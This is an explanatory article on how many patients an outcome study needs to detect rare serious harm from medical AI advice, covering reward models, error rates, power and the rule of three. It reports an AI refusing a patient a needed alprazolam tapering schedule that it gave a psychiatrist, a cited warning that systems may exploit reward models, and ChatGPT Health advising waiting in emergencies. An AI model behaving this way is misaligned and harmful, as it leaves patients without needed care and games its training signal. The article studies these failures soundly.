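# How many patients it takes to detect rare serious harm from medical AI advice

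## What an outcome study of medical AI is asked to show

Medical AI advice is guidance from an AI system about a particular patient, such as what the illness may be, which treatment to give, or how soon to see a doctor. The system is usually a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to answer what a user types. Some systems advise patients directly. For example, someone with a tight chest might describe it to a chatbot and use the reply to decide whether to call an ambulance or wait. Ranji's *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage* reports that about 16% of US adults consult a chatbot for health advice at least monthly. OpenAI says about 40 million people use its ChatGPT Health tool every day, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

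Other systems advise the clinician. AI Consult, a tool used in a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya, reads the clinician's notes during the visit, suggests diagnoses and treatments, and flags possible problems with a green, yellow or red alert. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, clinicians may ignore the tool and remain responsible for every decision, and patients never see its screen. The clinics' earlier software used decision trees for some common conditions and, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), struggled with the variety of patients who came in.

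A consultation is one occasion on which an AI system gives advice about one patient, to the patient or to a clinician. Harmful advice is advice that could cause serious harm if followed, and serious harm means death, a life-threatening event, an unplanned hospital admission or a lasting injury. Much harmful advice hurts nobody, because the patient ignores it or the illness passes. Serious harm may be very rare per consultation and still matter. If an AI seriously harms one patient in 20,000 consultations, a clinic with 20,000 consultations a year would see one case a year on average and probably not recognize it. At the same rate, ChatGPT Health would cause 20 serious harms a day if one in a hundred of its daily users had a consultation of this kind.

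### Three ways to validate the advice

Validators can follow the patients, ask experts to judge the advice, or test the system on prepared cases.

In an outcome study, researchers record which patients received AI advice and later count what happened to them, with or without a comparison group whose care involved no AI. Only this method covers the whole path from the advice to the patient's health, including the part people play in it. Ranji summarizes an experiment by Bean and colleagues, who gave members of the public common medical scenarios and asked them to decide whether and where to seek care. The language model did well on its own, but its accuracy dropped sharply when real users supplied the information, partly because they left out details or misread the reply.

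In expert review, clinicians rate the system's advice, often against another system's answer, without finding out how any patient fared. *ResidencyRL* (2026), for example, trained a model in simulated clinical encounters and then asked clinicians to compare it with the original model on 97 cases. The clinicians, who were not told which model was which, preferred the trained one in 87.6% of cases.

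In a test with prepared cases, the testers invent a patient, decide the right answer in advance and check whether the system gives it. The Mount Sinai researchers wrote 60 scenarios across 21 medical specialties, from minor complaints to emergencies, and three physicians used guidelines from 56 medical societies to decide how urgent each one was. The team ran each scenario under 16 sets of circumstances, varying details such as the patient's race or gender, a lack of insurance, or someone playing down the symptoms, for a total of 960 runs. In one asthma scenario, ChatGPT Health identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting.

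### Reward models and clinicians' approval

Expert judgments also go into building these systems. A reward model learns from people's preferences between answers and scores new ones by predicting how a rater would judge them. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) describes how one was used to train AMIE, Google's medical dialogue system. Raters saw a case, a conversation up to the patient's last message, and two possible replies, then chose one. The developers trained the reward model on these comparisons. AMIE then wrote replies to further prompts, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm adjusted AMIE toward replies with higher scores.

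Clinicians made few of those choices. A language model rated 2,440 of the roughly 4,480 pairs. In another 1,573, on cardiology and breast cancer, the developers counted the human expert's answer as better by default. A person chose between two machine-written replies in the remaining 470.

The usual formula for turning choices into scores, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their scores:

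P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers A is 50%, and if A scores one point higher, it is about 73%. Training fits the scores to the raters' choices and does not use the patient's later health. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) make the same point about preference training in general, where no later outcome shows whether the preferred answer was better.

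Approval can diverge from patients' health in several ways, and the effect of style is the best documented. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) studied models that interpret medical images and were trained on pairs of answers in which the reference answer always counted as the better one. Reference answers are often short and structured. The models copied their length and got better preference scores, but their medical accuracy did not improve.

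Doctors' preferences can also vary with their seniority. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), eye doctors compared AMIE's answers with a human author's, again without knowing which was which. Consultants, the most senior group, chose AMIE's answer in 36% of comparisons, fellows in 55% and residents in 67%. A reward model trained on the residents' choices would give high scores to a different kind of answer than one trained on the consultants' choices, and the percentages alone don't show which group's preferred answers would have been better for patients.

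If emergencies make up 1% of consultations, a random sample of 97 contains about one, and a system could mishandle that one and still win nearly every comparison. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) warns that a system may learn to exploit a reward model, and asks developers to check preference-trained systems on uncommon, high-consequence cases as well as on their average score.

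The most direct evidence comes from Kenya. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues found that experts rated the notes and treatment plans of clinicians with AI Consult more highly, but treatment failure did not differ significantly between the groups. There may still be a benefit too small for the trial to detect, but nobody could have worked out the size of a benefit or a harm from the experts' ratings.

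### Rates, errors and confidence intervals

Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 consultations at a group of clinics are soon followed by an unplanned hospital admission. The rate is the number of events divided by the number of consultations, here 1 in 1,000. If the clinics use no AI, this is the background rate, because illness puts some people in the hospital whatever advice they get. The clinics then adopt an AI tool, and the rate rises to 105 in 100,000. If the tool caused the change, its excess rate is 5 in 100,000, or 1 in 20,000.

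If the true admission rate is 1 in 1,000, roughly 95 out of 100 samples of 100,000 patients will have between about 80 and 120 admissions. A count of 105 instead of the expected 100 could therefore easily be due to chance.

A study can therefore go wrong in two directions. A false positive is a finding of a difference where none exists. Researchers fix the risk of this beforehand, at 1% or 5% in the account that *Biostatistics* gives for clinicians. At 5%, about five of every 100 studies of an AI that changes nothing would report that it changes something. A false negative is a failure to detect a difference that does exist. (Doctors use the same two terms for a test that wrongly flags or misses a disease; here they describe the study.)

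Power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a stated size if that difference exists. At 80% power, 80 of 100 identical studies would detect it and 20 would return a false negative. For the clinics above, with 100,000 patients in each group and true rates of 100 and 105 per 100,000, power is about 6%, only slightly higher than the false-positive rate.

Such a study would almost certainly find "no significant difference", and some readers would conclude that the tool is harmless. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, rejects that inference. A non-significant result means that the data would be unsurprising if the AI had no effect, but they would also be unsurprising under many other assumptions, including that the AI increases harm.

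A 95% confidence interval is more informative because it shows the range of true rates compatible with the data. If researchers see 10 serious harms in 10,000 consultations, their estimate is 1 per 1,000 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000. The 95% means that, over very many studies, 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate, provided the assumptions behind the calculation hold. It is not the probability that this particular interval contains the true rate. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of how people read such results, found that many overstate that certainty. The upper end of the interval matters most for safety, and here the data are compatible with a true rate nearly twice the estimate.

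### Omission and commission

A medical AI can err by recommending something inappropriate (an error of commission) or by leaving out something the patient needed (an error of omission). In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had specialists rate possible actions in real cases on a scale that combines appropriateness with the World Health Organization's grades of harm. Failing to order a vital test could therefore count as heavily as prescribing the wrong drug. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

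Recommending a dangerous dose is a clear error of commission. Patients with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and a chatbot that tells a patient to take the weekly dose every day may kill her. If she falls ill, a reviewer can connect the harm to the advice from her case alone, because the chat log contains the instruction, too many tablets are missing from the box, and her blood tests show the known effects of an overdose.

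A missed emergency is an omission, so it leaves much less evidence. Suppose a real patient gets the reply from the asthma scenario, waits, and reaches the hospital the next day in respiratory failure. The hospital records a severe asthma attack, which is an ordinary reason for admission, and there is no wrong drug to find. To blame the advice, a reviewer has to learn that the patient consulted a chatbot, obtain the conversation, and judge whether the patient would have come in sooner without the reply and whether earlier treatment would have prevented the respiratory failure.

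Singh and colleagues, who work at a company that deploys clinical AI, describe how this can go unnoticed across a whole organization. Their framework has no test results so far. In their example, doctors at a group of clinics habitually send too few patients to cardiologists, and a system that learns from those doctors suggests the referral less and less often. The few patients who needed it get worse, and their records show heart failure taking its usual course. Knowing the outcomes is not enough to reveal the harm, because a patient who got worse without a referral might have got worse anyway.

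Reviewers who read only the text can overlook omissions too. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) scored harm from omission separately from harm from commission. In one scenario, a patient has no doctor who will prescribe more alprazolam and ten days left of the drug, a sedative that can cause seizures if stopped abruptly. Claude Opus refused to give the patient a tapering schedule, but gave one when the question came from a psychiatrist. Across the benchmark, one AI grader using a physician's protocol found omission harm in 551 replies. A second AI grader with a different rubric scored 477 of those as harmless. Two physicians who applied the second rubric agreed with that grader at least about as well as they agreed with each other, which suggests that the rubric caused the grader to miss these harms. Gringras built the scenarios to set caution against clinical need, so the proportions do not apply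 to ordinary consultations.

### Three questions about the same harm

People who ask whether a medical AI is safe may want to know whether a given harm has happened at all, whether its rate is below some limit, or whether its rate is higher than it would be without the AI. The studies needed to answer these three questions differ in size by a factor of a hundred or more.

One well-documented case is enough to show that a harm has happened. But if the harm occurs in 1 in 20,000 consultations, a study needs tens of thousands of consultations to be likely to include a case.

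A health service might tolerate no more than 1 serious harm in 10,000 consultations. To show that the rate is below this limit, a study has to produce a confidence interval whose upper end is below it. If the true rate is half the limit, the study needs on the order of 200,000 consultations to have a good chance of succeeding. It needs more if the true rate is closer to the limit.

To show that harm is more frequent with the AI than without it, researchers have to compare two groups and detect a small difference between two much larger counts, both of which vary by chance. For the clinics with 100 and 105 admissions per 100,000, that takes more than six million patients in each group at 80% power. The comparison also measures only the net effect, so a tool that puts five patients in the hospital and keeps five others out shows no excess.

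The two smaller figures assume that reviewers can tell when the AI caused a harm. They usually can with the methotrexate overdose, but often can't with the asthma patient. Researchers who count admissions at those clinics then find 21 admissions in every 20,000 consultations, 20 of which would have happened without the advice.

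## Working out how often harmful advice injures a patient

Researchers choose the size of an outcome study before they know how often the harm occurs, so they have to estimate the rate first. For a rare harm there is seldom a published rate to use, but the path from advice to injury has several steps, and each step is easier to estimate than the whole. For a missed emergency, the calculation is:

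rate of serious harm = share of consultations that are emergencies × miss rate × share of patients who follow the advice × probability that the delay causes serious harm

The miss rate is the share of true emergencies for which the AI recommends less urgent care than the patient needs. Such a miss is also called under-triage (triage is the sorting of patients by urgency).

Suppose that 1% of consultations are emergencies, the AI misses 10% of them, half of those patients follow the advice, and the delay seriously harms one in ten of the patients who follow it. All four values are assumptions. In a million consultations there are then 10,000 emergencies. The AI misses 1,000, 500 patients wait as advised, and 50 of them come to serious harm:

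1% × 10% × 50% × 10% = 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000

A study would record fewer than 50 harms, because some patients go to a hospital outside the study and others never answer the follow-up call. Ascertainment is the share of harms a study records. If it is 70% (also an assumption), researchers would count 35 harms in a million consultations, or about 1 in 29,000. They should plan the study around that lower rate.

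Each value applies only to the patients who remain after the previous step. The third, for example, is the share of patients with a missed emergency who follow the advice, which may differ from the share of all users who follow it. Most published figures cover a wider group than the calculation needs.

### How many consultations are emergencies

Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026), in *How people use Copilot for Health*, classified more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot. About 41% asked for general health information, 10.9% were about symptoms and 8.0% about a condition or its care. A third of the symptom conversations, or 3.6% of the total, were about new or unexpected symptoms.

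These categories describe what people asked, not how urgent it was, but they give some idea of the possible range for emergencies. If 1% of all health conversations were emergencies and all of those began with a new symptom, more than a quarter of new-symptom conversations would be emergencies, which seems too many. The 1% is more plausible as a share of conversations about symptoms and conditions, which are also more like consultations. Emergencies would then make up about 0.2% of all health conversations.

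Telephone helplines have better records. *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* (Lewis, Stone and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 3.6 million calls about adults to NHS 111, the English helpline for urgent but not life-threatening problems. Call handlers sent an ambulance in 11.5% of the calls and advised going to an emergency department in another 6.6%. Those shares reflect the handlers' caution as well as the patients' illnesses, since paramedics took no one to the emergency department in about 30% of the ambulance cases.

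Sexton, Grimley and colleagues (2025) used a stricter measure in *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*. They linked 98,946 helpline calls to hospital records and looked at how urgent hospital staff judged each caller who arrived within 24 hours. Staff put 3,003 callers, or 3% of all the calls, in the top two of five urgency levels. The sample left out callers whom the first call handler sent straight to emergency care, so the share among all callers is probably higher. A chatbot's share is probably lower than the helpline's, because people take much smaller worries to a chatbot than to a helpline.

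### How often people miss emergencies

The same calls give a miss rate for human triage. After the first call, a clinician, usually a nurse, phoned the patient back and reassessed the urgency. Hospital staff later judged 3,003 of the patients very urgent or worse. The clinicians had rated 493 of these, or 16.4%, as able to wait longer than six hours. After Sexton and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, the odds of such a miss were seven times as high at one of the three services as at another.

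The 16.4% could be too high or too low. Some patients will have become sicker between the call and the hospital, so the clinician may have been right at the time. But the 3,003 patients don't include anyone who stayed at home after the clinician wrongly reassured them.

The non-clinical call handlers, who had spoken to these patients first using a computer script, rated only about 5% of them that low. This comparison favors the handlers because the sample includes only patients they had passed on for urgent assessment. They also erred heavily toward urgency. Only 21% of the patients they said needed care within two hours went to an emergency department, compared with 46% of those the clinicians rated the same way.

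Other published rates look lower because they have a different denominator. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* cites a systematic review in which out-of-hours telephone triage was safe for 97% of all patients, 89% of patients with high urgency, and 46% in high-risk groups. The 3% of decisions that were unsafe understates the miss rate because it averages over many patients who had no emergency to miss. The comparable figure is the 11% of high-urgency patients whose triage was unsafe, which is close to the assumed 10%. The Danish rates in *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage* are also shares of all calls. A panel of physicians found clinically relevant under-triage in 7.3% of calls handled by general practitioners and 3.7% of those handled by nurses.

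Emergency physicians also miss emergencies, even though they can examine the patient. A US government review found that they missed 17% of strokes on average, but 4% when the patient had weakness and 40% when the patient was dizzy. An AI's miss rate will also depend on which emergencies patients describe to it. *CARE-Bench* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of clear emergencies in the Mount Sinai test. With that miss rate, the example gives about 1 serious harm in 3,900 consultations.

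Human miss rates matter because the AI's excess rate depends on what the patient would have done without the AI. Suppose the AI replaces a helpline that misses 16.4% of emergencies, and the other three values stay the same. Serious harm then falls from 8.2 to 5 per 100,000 consultations, although the AI still harms 1 patient in 20,000. All 5 harmed patients count as excess if they would otherwise have gone straight to the hospital, but none do if they would have stayed at home.

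### Whether the patient follows the advice

In *To what extent do callers follow the advice given*, Nakubulwa, Greenfield and colleagues (2022) linked NHS 111 calls in London to records of later care. Where the records included the advice, callers followed it 49% of the time, close to the assumed 50%. Callers told to look after themselves followed the advice 81% of the time, and callers told to go to an emergency department followed it 43% of the time. A patient whose emergency is missed is advised to wait, so 81% is more relevant here than the assumed 50%.

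This estimate is probably still too high. The researchers counted self-care advice as followed if the caller had no further contact with the urgent care services in their data, which did not include ordinary doctor's appointments. Most people told to look after themselves also get better, whereas a patient with a missed emergency may get worse and seek help despite the advice. Lewis and colleagues found that 18% of adults told to look after themselves went to an emergency department within two days, most of them within four hours. Of all the callers who went to an emergency department after being told to look after themselves or see a primary care service, 37% needed admission. Some of these patients may have avoided serious harm because they ignored the advice.

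For chatbots, much of the evidence is self-reported. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. In a West Health–Gallup survey, 14% of respondents said they had skipped a doctor's visit because of what an AI told them, according to FOX 5 NY's *AI shaping our health care decisions*. A US poll by the health policy organization KFF (2026) found that 58% of adults who had used AI for physical health advice later saw a clinician. Many of the other 42% presumably didn't need to see one.

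*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured behavior directly by randomly offering patients at a Chinese hospital a chatbot before their appointments, in a trial with more than 10,000 visits. The chatbot usually attached warnings to medicines and readily recommended tests. Only 17% of the patients offered it used it, but among those who did, it lowered the percentage who got a prescription by an estimated 27 points and raised the percentage who had a test by an estimated 16 points. The advice influenced care even though a doctor made the final decision. But every patient already had an appointment, so we can't use the trial to estimate how many sick people a chatbot would keep at home.

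When the AI advises a clinician instead, this step is the share of its advice that the clinician acts on.

### Whether the delay causes serious harm

The last probability is an increase in risk, so it covers only harm that prompt care would have prevented. Half of the 493 patients whom the helpline clinicians under-triaged were admitted to hospital. Using 50% in the calculation would overstate the increase, because many of them would have needed admission however early they arrived.

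For a rough comparison, the US government review of emergency departments estimated 7.4 million misdiagnoses a year and about 370,000 serious harms from them, according to Relias Media's *Several Groups ‘Deeply Concerned’ About AHRQ’s ED Diagnostics Report*. That is one serious harm for every 20 misdiagnoses, or 5%, half the assumed value. The review counted only death and permanent disability as serious, and its misdiagnoses included many illnesses that were not emergencies. The rate for missed emergencies should therefore be higher than 5% when life-threatening events and avoidable admissions also count as serious harm.

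Emergency medicine organizations dispute the estimates and say that the review "makes misleading, incomplete, and erroneous conclusions". One weakness is that the overall rates came from three studies with 1,758 patients in total. The review's serious-harm rate of 0.3% corresponds to about five people in a group of that size. In Relias Media's *ED Physicians Dispute Claims of High Diagnostic Error Rates*, the reviewers replied that two independent studies supported a death rate of 0.2% to 0.3%. They added that 0.2% would mean diagnostic error caused 6.7% of deaths associated with emergency departments, in line with the 5.2% to 13% found in autopsy studies. One critic, Panthagani, answered that she had already addressed the supporting studies. The autopsy comparison makes it less likely that the death rate is wrong by a factor of ten, but it could still be wrong by a factor of two or more.

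### A second calculation for a dangerous dose

A dangerous dose reaches the patient by a different route, and a clinician or pharmacist may stop it on the way:

rate of serious harm = share of consultations that ask about a dose × share of those answers that give a dangerous dose × probability that nobody catches it × share of patients who take it × probability that it causes serious harm

In the Copilot data, about 12% of the conversations on symptoms and conditions were about medicines, supplements and treatments or their safety. Not all of these ask how much to take, so assume 5%. Assume also that 1% of the answers give a dangerous dose, that a professional catches half of them, that half of the remaining patients take the dose, and that it seriously harms one in ten:

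5% × 1% × 50% × 50% × 10% = 0.00125%, or 1 in 80,000

The chance that someone catches the error depends heavily on the setting. A pharmacist checks a prescription but doesn't see what a chatbot later tells the patient. The woman who takes her weekly methotrexate every day already has the tablets at home. If nobody can catch the error, the rate doubles to 1 in 40,000.

When an AI suggests doses to a doctor, both the doctor and the pharmacist can stop a dangerous dose before it reaches the patient. If each stops 80% of them, 4% get through. If patients take everything they are given, the rate is 1 in 500,000. But the 80% figures are assumptions too, and multiplying the two miss rates assumes that the pharmacist is as good at spotting the errors the doctor missed as any others. The pharmacist may well be worse at spotting them, because an error that looked plausible to the doctor is likely to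 look plausible to the pharmacist.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected 15,555 health conversations from ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and had another language model score the replies for safety. The model rated about one in five conversations high-risk. One of the researchers then read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found harmful treatment advice in a quarter of them, which suggests that it appears in roughly 5% of all health conversations. Harmful treatment advice here includes unsafe home remedies and dosage guidance without safeguards, so dangerous doses must be rarer.

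The one in five cannot go straight into the calculation, because a probability of harm applies only to the kind of advice it describes. If 20% of conversations contained harmful advice, half the users followed it and it seriously harmed one in ten of those, there would be 1 serious harm in every 100 conversations. Someone who asked a health question every week could then expect a serious injury about every two years, which is not credible. The model gave its high-risk rating to many replies that lacked a warning or a referral, and the chance that such a reply leads to serious harm is far below 10%.

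A study that counts every serious harm from this AI would have to detect 5 missed emergencies and 1.25 dangerous doses per 100,000 consultations, a combined rate of about 1 case in 16,000.

### How far a wrong guess moves the answer

The estimated rate of serious harm is the product of four values, so a tenfold error in any one of them changes it tenfold. If emergencies make up 0.1% of consultations instead of 1%, the rate falls from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 200,000. The table changes one value at a time and holds the other three constant. The low value for emergencies and both values for harm from delay are assumptions, and the rest are rounded from the figures above.

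| Step | Example | Low and high values | Resulting rate of serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations that are emergencies | 1% | 0.1% and 3% | 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 6,700 |
| Emergencies the AI misses | 10% | 5% and 52% | 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 3,800 |
| Patients who follow the advice | 50% | 14% and 81% | 1 in 71,000 and 1 in 12,000 |
| Delays that cause serious harm | 10% | 1% and 20% | 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 10,000 |

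Increasing the share of patients who follow the advice affects the result least, because even a share of 100% would at most double the result. Developers can measure the miss rate with test cases before any patient uses the system.

The share of consultations that are emergencies is poorly known, but the companies that store the conversations could estimate it fairly cheaply. If clinicians read a random sample of 10,000 consultations and found 100 emergencies, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.8% to 1.2%. A rough count would be better than a guess, though the clinicians would have to judge urgency from the text alone, which is harder than judging it in a hospital.

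Estimates of the harm from delay will probably stay the least certain. Researchers can't ethically make patients with emergencies wait, so they have to compare people who arrived early with people who arrived late. Those groups differ in other ways. For example, the sickest patients often come in fastest, which can make delay look safer than it is.

Several values may also be wrong at once. Using all the low values gives a rate of serious harm of about 1 in 14 million, and using all the high ones gives about 1 in 400. Neither extreme is likely, but researchers who plan a study around a rate of 1 in 20,000 are relying on an estimate that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

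### Why a very small rate can still matter

OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that 40 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT health questions each day, counting all of ChatGPT. Mount Sinai gave this figure for the ChatGPT Health tool, and Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) applied it to US adults using that tool.

Suppose that 19% of the 40 million have a conversation about symptoms or a condition, as in the Copilot data, and that each conversation is a consultation like those in the example. At 1 serious harm in 20,000 consultations, there would be about 380 serious harms a day. At 1 in 200,000, there would be 38 a day, or nearly 14,000 a year. Yet at that lower rate, a trial that gave AI advice in 100,000 consultations would more likely than not see no cases. These numbers illustrate the effect of scale and are not an estimate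 of how many people ChatGPT injures, since nobody has measured the values behind them for ChatGPT's users.

Benefits grow with the number of users in the same way. OpenAI describes a woman in San Francisco who asked ChatGPT about her mother's sudden loss of vision, which the family had blamed on fatigue. ChatGPT warned of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke, and the mother went to the hospital. Companies pick such stories to show their products at their best. But if a chatbot sends one person in 20,000 to the hospital in time who would otherwise have stayed at home, that is also about 380 people a day.

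## How many patients to follow before one injury is seen

An outcome study can be smallest when researchers can recognize every serious harm the AI caused, as with the methotrexate overdose. They then don't need a comparison group. They follow people who each received advice in one consultation and wait for a case.

Let p be the probability that a consultation leads to serious harm. The probability that it doesn't is 1 − p, and the probability that none of n consultations does is (1 − p)^n, provided that harm in one consultation doesn't make harm in another more or less likely. Therefore:

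probability of at least one serious harm = 1 − (1 − p)^n

In the running example, p is 1 in 20,000. On average, 20,000 consultations will include one serious harm, but the probability of seeing at least one is only 63%. The formula also gives 63% for 3,000 people and an event that affects 1 in 3,000, although *Safety and Tolerability of Mass Diethylcarbamazine and Albendazole Administration*, a study of two drugs against a parasitic disease in Kenya, cites a World Health Organization estimate of 95%.

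For a 95% chance of seeing at least one injury among n patients, the chance of seeing none must be 5%, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where p is each patient's risk of injury. Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3, and for small p the denominator is about −p, so n ≈ 3/p. For an 80% chance, 0.20 replaces 0.05 and n ≈ 1.6/p.

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least three cases, researchers must follow enough patients that the probabilities of seeing none, one and two add up to 5%. For rare independent events, the Poisson distribution gives these probabilities. If m is the expected number of cases, then e^−m × (1 + m + m²/2) = 0.05, so m ≈ 6.3. The number of patients needed is therefore n ≈ 6.3/p, where p is the risk of injury per patient.

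| Rate of serious harm | Patients for an 80% chance of one case | Patients for a 95% chance of one case | Patients for a 95% chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,600 | 3,000 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16,000 | 30,000 | 63,000 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 32,000 | 60,000 | 126,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 161,000 | 300,000 | 630,000 |

In the running example, a study therefore needs 60,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If it detects only 70% of cases, it needs about 86,000 patients for the same chance of seeing at least one, or 180,000 for at least three. If the true rate is ten times lower than estimated, even a study that detected every case would need 600,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing one.

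### What zero cases can rule out

If researchers find no harm in a study of n independent consultations, they can use the same equation to work out how high the true rate could still be. Solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) traces the rule in the medical literature back to 1975. The best-known statement of the rule is in Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*. They wrote that if none of n patients has an event, we can be 95% confident that the chance of it is "at most 3 in n".

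Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, quoted that sentence as a reminder to surgeons who claimed zero deaths from keyhole surgery. They applied the rule to published series of appendix and gallbladder operations, none of which had reported a blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. They recommended the rule for more than 30 patients, though even with 20 it gives 15%, compared with the exact figure of 14%.

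The upper bound is the rate at which only 5% of studies of this size would find no injuries. The true rate could be far lower, or zero. For 99% confidence the bound rises to about 4.6/n, which is why *Statistician expert witnesses in agreement on relative hazards* gives 3,000 to 5,000 as the number of patients without an event needed to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% to 99% confidence. For 95% confidence, statistical software may print 3.7/n instead of 3/n. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that an ordinary 95% interval leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so when the count is zero its upper end is a 97.5% bound. With that bound, 60,000 consultations without harm would rule out rates above 1 in 16,000 rather than 1 in 20,000.

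All of this assumes that the study would have detected any harm that occurred. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it and how long they followed the patients. If a study detects 70% of harms and finds none in 60,000 consultations, the upper bound on the rate of harm is about 1 in 14,000.

Adding the upper bounds for separate kinds of injury also gives too high a bound for the total. Suppose 60,000 consultations produce no missed-emergency injuries and no dangerous-dose injuries. The bound for each is 1 in 20,000, and adding them gives 1 in 10,000. But the study found no injury of either kind, so the bound for both together is still 1 in 20,000. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns about combining bounds this way, because each is already pessimistic and the result is more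 pessimistic than the stated 95%.

### Why one case is rarely enough

One well-documented methotrexate overdose proves that the AI can cause such a harm, but it is very little evidence of how often this happens. If a study finds one case in 60,000 consultations, the two-sided 95% interval for the rate runs from about 1 in 2.4 million to 1 in 10,800. At the 7.6 million daily ChatGPT consultations assumed earlier, that interval would mean 3 to 700 serious harms a day.

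A single case also can't show whether the harm is concentrated in one illness or one group of patients. The Kenyan drug study set three events as the minimum for a warning, and enrolled 10,000 people to look for events that affect 1 in 3,000. That gives a 96% chance of seeing at least one event but only a 65% chance of seeing at least three. A 95% chance of at least three would take about 19,000 people.

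*Safety and Effectiveness of Motherwort Injection for Hemostasis and Menstrual Regulation*, a study protocol, allows a larger margin, with a planned enrollment of 20,000 patients. An earlier study had found adverse reactions in 0.079% of patients, so 3,800 would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The researchers chose the larger number partly to estimate the rate more precisely. With 20,000 patients they should see about 16 reactions, which would put the rate between about 0.05% and 0.13%.

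Once a study has recorded a case, 3/n no longer applies. The exact method looks for the rate at which the probability of seeing this many cases or fewer is 5%. For one case, the equation is e^−m × (1 + m) = 0.05, so m is 4.7 and the bound is 4.7/n. (The Clopper–Pearson method does the same with the binomial distribution, and the results differ noticeably only in small samples.)

| Serious harms recorded | 95% upper bound | Bound after 60,000 consultations | Consultations needed for a bound of 1 in 20,000 |
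|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 1 in 12,600 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 1 in 9,500 | 126,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 1 in 7,700 | 155,000 |

Suppose a health service wants to show that the rate of serious harm is below 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, 30,000 consultations without serious harm would be enough. But if the true rate is 1 in 20,000, a study of that size has only a 22% chance of recording no serious harm, so it would usually fail even though the AI meets the limit. A study of 200,000 consultations could record up to 12 serious harms and still put the upper bound below 1 in 10,000. At the same true rate, it would have about a 79% chance of succeeding.

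### How many people take a new drug before approval

New drugs reach patients after much smaller studies. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline agreed with Japan and the United States, covers drugs taken for more than six months for conditions that are not life-threatening. It anticipates that about 1,500 people will have taken the drug in total. Usually 300 to 600 of them should take it for six months, and 100 for a year. If none of those 100 has a serious adverse event, the guideline concludes that the true one-year rate is no more than 3%, in line with the rule of three.

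For a harm that none of the 1,500 people had, the bound would be 1 in 500. If the drug harmed 1 in 20,000 people, the chance of seeing at least one case among them would be 7%. The regulators accept this and state that they don't expect trials before approval to characterize events rarer than 1 in 1,000. Chinese guidance on drug monitoring, cited in *Safety and efficacy of compound methyl salicylate liniment for topical pain*, recommends that manufacturers include at least 3,000 patients, which lowers the bound to 1 in 1,000.

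The European guideline calls for a safety database larger than the usual 1,500 patients when researchers need to measure a specific rare harm that they already expect, or when the benefit is small or uncertain. Missed emergencies are an expected harm of medical AI, so this exception is arguably a better precedent than the usual 1,500, though developers could still argue from these numbers that nobody should ask them for a study of 60,000 patients.

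### Two AI studies that recorded no harm

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic described their symptoms to AMIE before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched every chat live and would have stopped it if the patient seemed at risk of harm, became very distressed or asked to end it. No chat had to be stopped.

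By the rule of three, the rate of such safety stops could still be as high as 3%. A fairly dangerous AI that caused serious harm in 1 in 1,000 consultations would still cause none in about 90% of studies with 100 patients. The researchers switched to a faster model after 50 conversations to reduce delays, so the upper limit for either model alone is about 6%.

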